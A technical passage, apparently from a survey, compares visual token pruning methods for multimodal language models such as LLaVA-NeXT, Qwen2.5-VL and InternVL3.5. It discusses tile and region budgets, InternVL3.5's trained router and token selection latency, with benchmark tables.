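HiRED's low average mostly reflects its harder tests. It keeps 98.4% of the performance on its four general tests but 87.3% on the text-rich ones, where DocVQA falls from 73.4 to 60.8 and ChartQA from 54.8 to 42.0. HERO does little better on ChartQA, at 42.8. Methods whose only text-rich test is TextVQA might lose just as much on documents and charts.

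Equal budgets can also do well if the selection within each tile is good. *Structured Redundancy Modeling for Efficient Visual Token Pruning in High-Resolution MLLMs* (Song, Kim and Kong, 2026) kept 64 tokens in the thumbnail and in each tile of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the same equal split as in the example, and retained 98.2% of the model's performance on nine tests. The tests and baselines differ from those in the table, but the result makes it doubtful that unequal budgets are essential.

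None of the five methods in the table has published results on InternVL, so it is unknown whether their gains hold there. Liu and colleagues tested a second tiled model, LLaVA-OneVision, and kept 90.5% of its performance with 10% of the tokens. InternVL can use 12 tiles, in which case their formula would let a tile's budget fall at most 8% below an equal share. Plain tiles would be less likely to lose too many tokens, but the budgets would adapt less to the image.

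Jiang and colleagues used a simpler division on InternVL3.5-8B, keeping half of the thumbnail's 256 tokens and giving the rest of the budget to the tiles. For an image with six tiles, a 10% budget would leave only 51 tokens for all six tiles combined.

As in Qwen2.5-VL, pruning lowered the image's share of attention, here from 25.8% to 15.8%. The whole drop came from the tiles, whose share fell to a quarter of what it had been, while the thumbnail's share rose by 26%. The model may therefore give the tile tokens too little weight even if the right ones survive, so Jiang and colleagues correct attention using separate factors for the tiles and the thumbnail.

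### Regions instead of tiles in Qwen

These schemes do not carry over directly to Qwen's models, which use a single grid and so have no tiles to divide a budget among and no thumbnail to guide the division. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder also lacks a class token, and the model has no matching text encoder for comparing the question with parts of the image. Song and colleagues replace the class token with the summed attention between patches and do not use the question.

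A pruning method can divide the grid of tokens into regions after encoding. *GridPrune* (2025) uses square zones, uses the question to help set each zone's budget, and then selects tokens within each zone. *Spectral Heat Flow for Conservative Token Condensation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeatedly splits the grid into quarters where needed, producing regions of different sizes, and gives each region a budget proportional to its importance score. *S²Prune* first gives every coarse region one token, then distributes the rest by score.

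Such regions have an advantage over real tiles because the encoder has already processed the image as a whole. A border through a word therefore affects only how many tokens each half may keep, not how the model encodes the word. But small print in a plain region faces the same risk as in the advertisement. The method with quarters can leave a region with no tokens, and the single token that *S²Prune* guarantees cannot represent a line of text. Qwen also has no thumbnail to compensate for the lost tokens.

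### InternVL3.5's trained router

InternVL3.5 (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) is instead trained to work with shorter tiles. In the Flash versions, a router called ViR shortens simple tiles from 256 tokens to 64. The shorter version merges 16 patches into each token rather than four, so every part of the tile remains in the sequence at a coarser level.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ViCO*, describe the training, which has two stages:

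1. **Consistency training.** The model sees images in which a random share of the tiles has 64 tokens. It learns to give the same answers as a frozen copy that sees 256 tokens for every tile.
2. **Router training.** With the rest of the model frozen, the developers measure how much shortening a tile changes the model's output. A small network learns to predict from the encoder's output whether the change will be large. It keeps such tiles at 256 tokens.

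The router doesn't use the question when it chooses. The table shows InternVL3.5-8B's scores on five text-rich tests and its average over those five and three others.

| Version | DocVQA | ChartQA | InfoVQA | TextVQA | OCRBench | Average relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tiles at 256 tokens | 91.3 | 86.5 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 84.0 | 100 |
| Trained router | 90.8 | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 | 99.6 |
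| Random choice of tiles | 88.8 | 85.9 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 83.0 | 97.6 |
| All tiles at 64 tokens | 85.8 | 84.5 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Router without consistency training | 57.9 | 78.0 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 75.1 | 87.9 |
| FastV | 87.5 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 95.9 |

The router shortened 55% of the tiles on average, leaving about 59% of the visual tokens. It shortened 60% of the tiles on DocVQA but only 21% on the denser InfoVQA, so the token budget depends on the whole image's content as well as each tile's.

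Consistency training accounts for much of the success. After this training, even a random choice of tiles beats FastV at a similar average reduction, and shortening every tile lowers performance by less than 5%. The trained choice adds another two points on average and 5.3 on InfoVQA. FastV had no such training, so the comparison reflects the value of retraining more than the difference between merging and deleting tokens.

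This evidence on text is much stronger than the evidence for the tile-budget methods, but it covers a milder reduction in tokens. The router always keeps at least 25% of the tokens, and using it on another model would require retraining that model. Cui and colleagues measured 1.97 times the throughput for the first word of the answer when they removed half of the visual tokens and asked a short question.

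### The time it takes to choose

A pruning method also has to choose its tokens quickly, because on long sequences choosing them can take up most of the time that pruning saves. DivPrune and CDPruner select tokens one at a time, and each choice depends on the previous ones, so keeping 2,770 tokens takes about 2,770 steps that a GPU cannot run in parallel.

Song and colleagues' method, SFPruner, scores all tokens at once. A token's score is the product of three factors:

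importance × distinctiveness × (1 − similarity to its closest higher-scoring token)

Distinctiveness measures how unusual a token's vector is within the image. If a token is nearly identical to a better-scoring one, the last factor is close to zero. The method then keeps the highest-scoring tokens in a single step.

Song and colleagues tested all three on Qwen2.5-VL with MME images enlarged to 9,216 visual tokens, keeping 30%. Times are in milliseconds.

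| Method | Selection | Whole prefill |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 1,813 |
| CDPruner | 576 | 1,658 |
| DivPrune | 458 | 1,547 |
| SFPruner | 28 | 1,114 |

Excluding selection time, all three methods take about 1,085 milliseconds, so removing 70% of the tokens saves about 730 milliseconds. Choosing the tokens uses up almost four fifths of that saving in CDPruner, nearly two thirds in DivPrune and 4% in SFPruner. Even SFPruner shortens the prefill by only 39%, probably because the measured time includes the encoder, which still processes the whole image. At 16,384 tokens, selection took 50 milliseconds with SFPruner and between 1.5 and 2.6 seconds with the other two.

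The test at 9,216 tokens measured speed but not accuracy. At about 1,280 tokens, a more usual length for Qwen2.5-VL, keeping 20% of the tokens retained 96.5% of the performance on eight tests with SFPruner and 96.2% with CDPruner. With SFPruner, the TextVQA score fell from 85.3 to 79.8.

Dividing the image into regions could also reduce the computation needed for selection. For 9,216 tokens, comparing every token with every other takes about 85 million comparisons. Comparing tokens only within 16 equal regions takes a sixteenth as many, and the regions can be processed in parallel. However, the method can then no longer detect when two regions contain the same thing.
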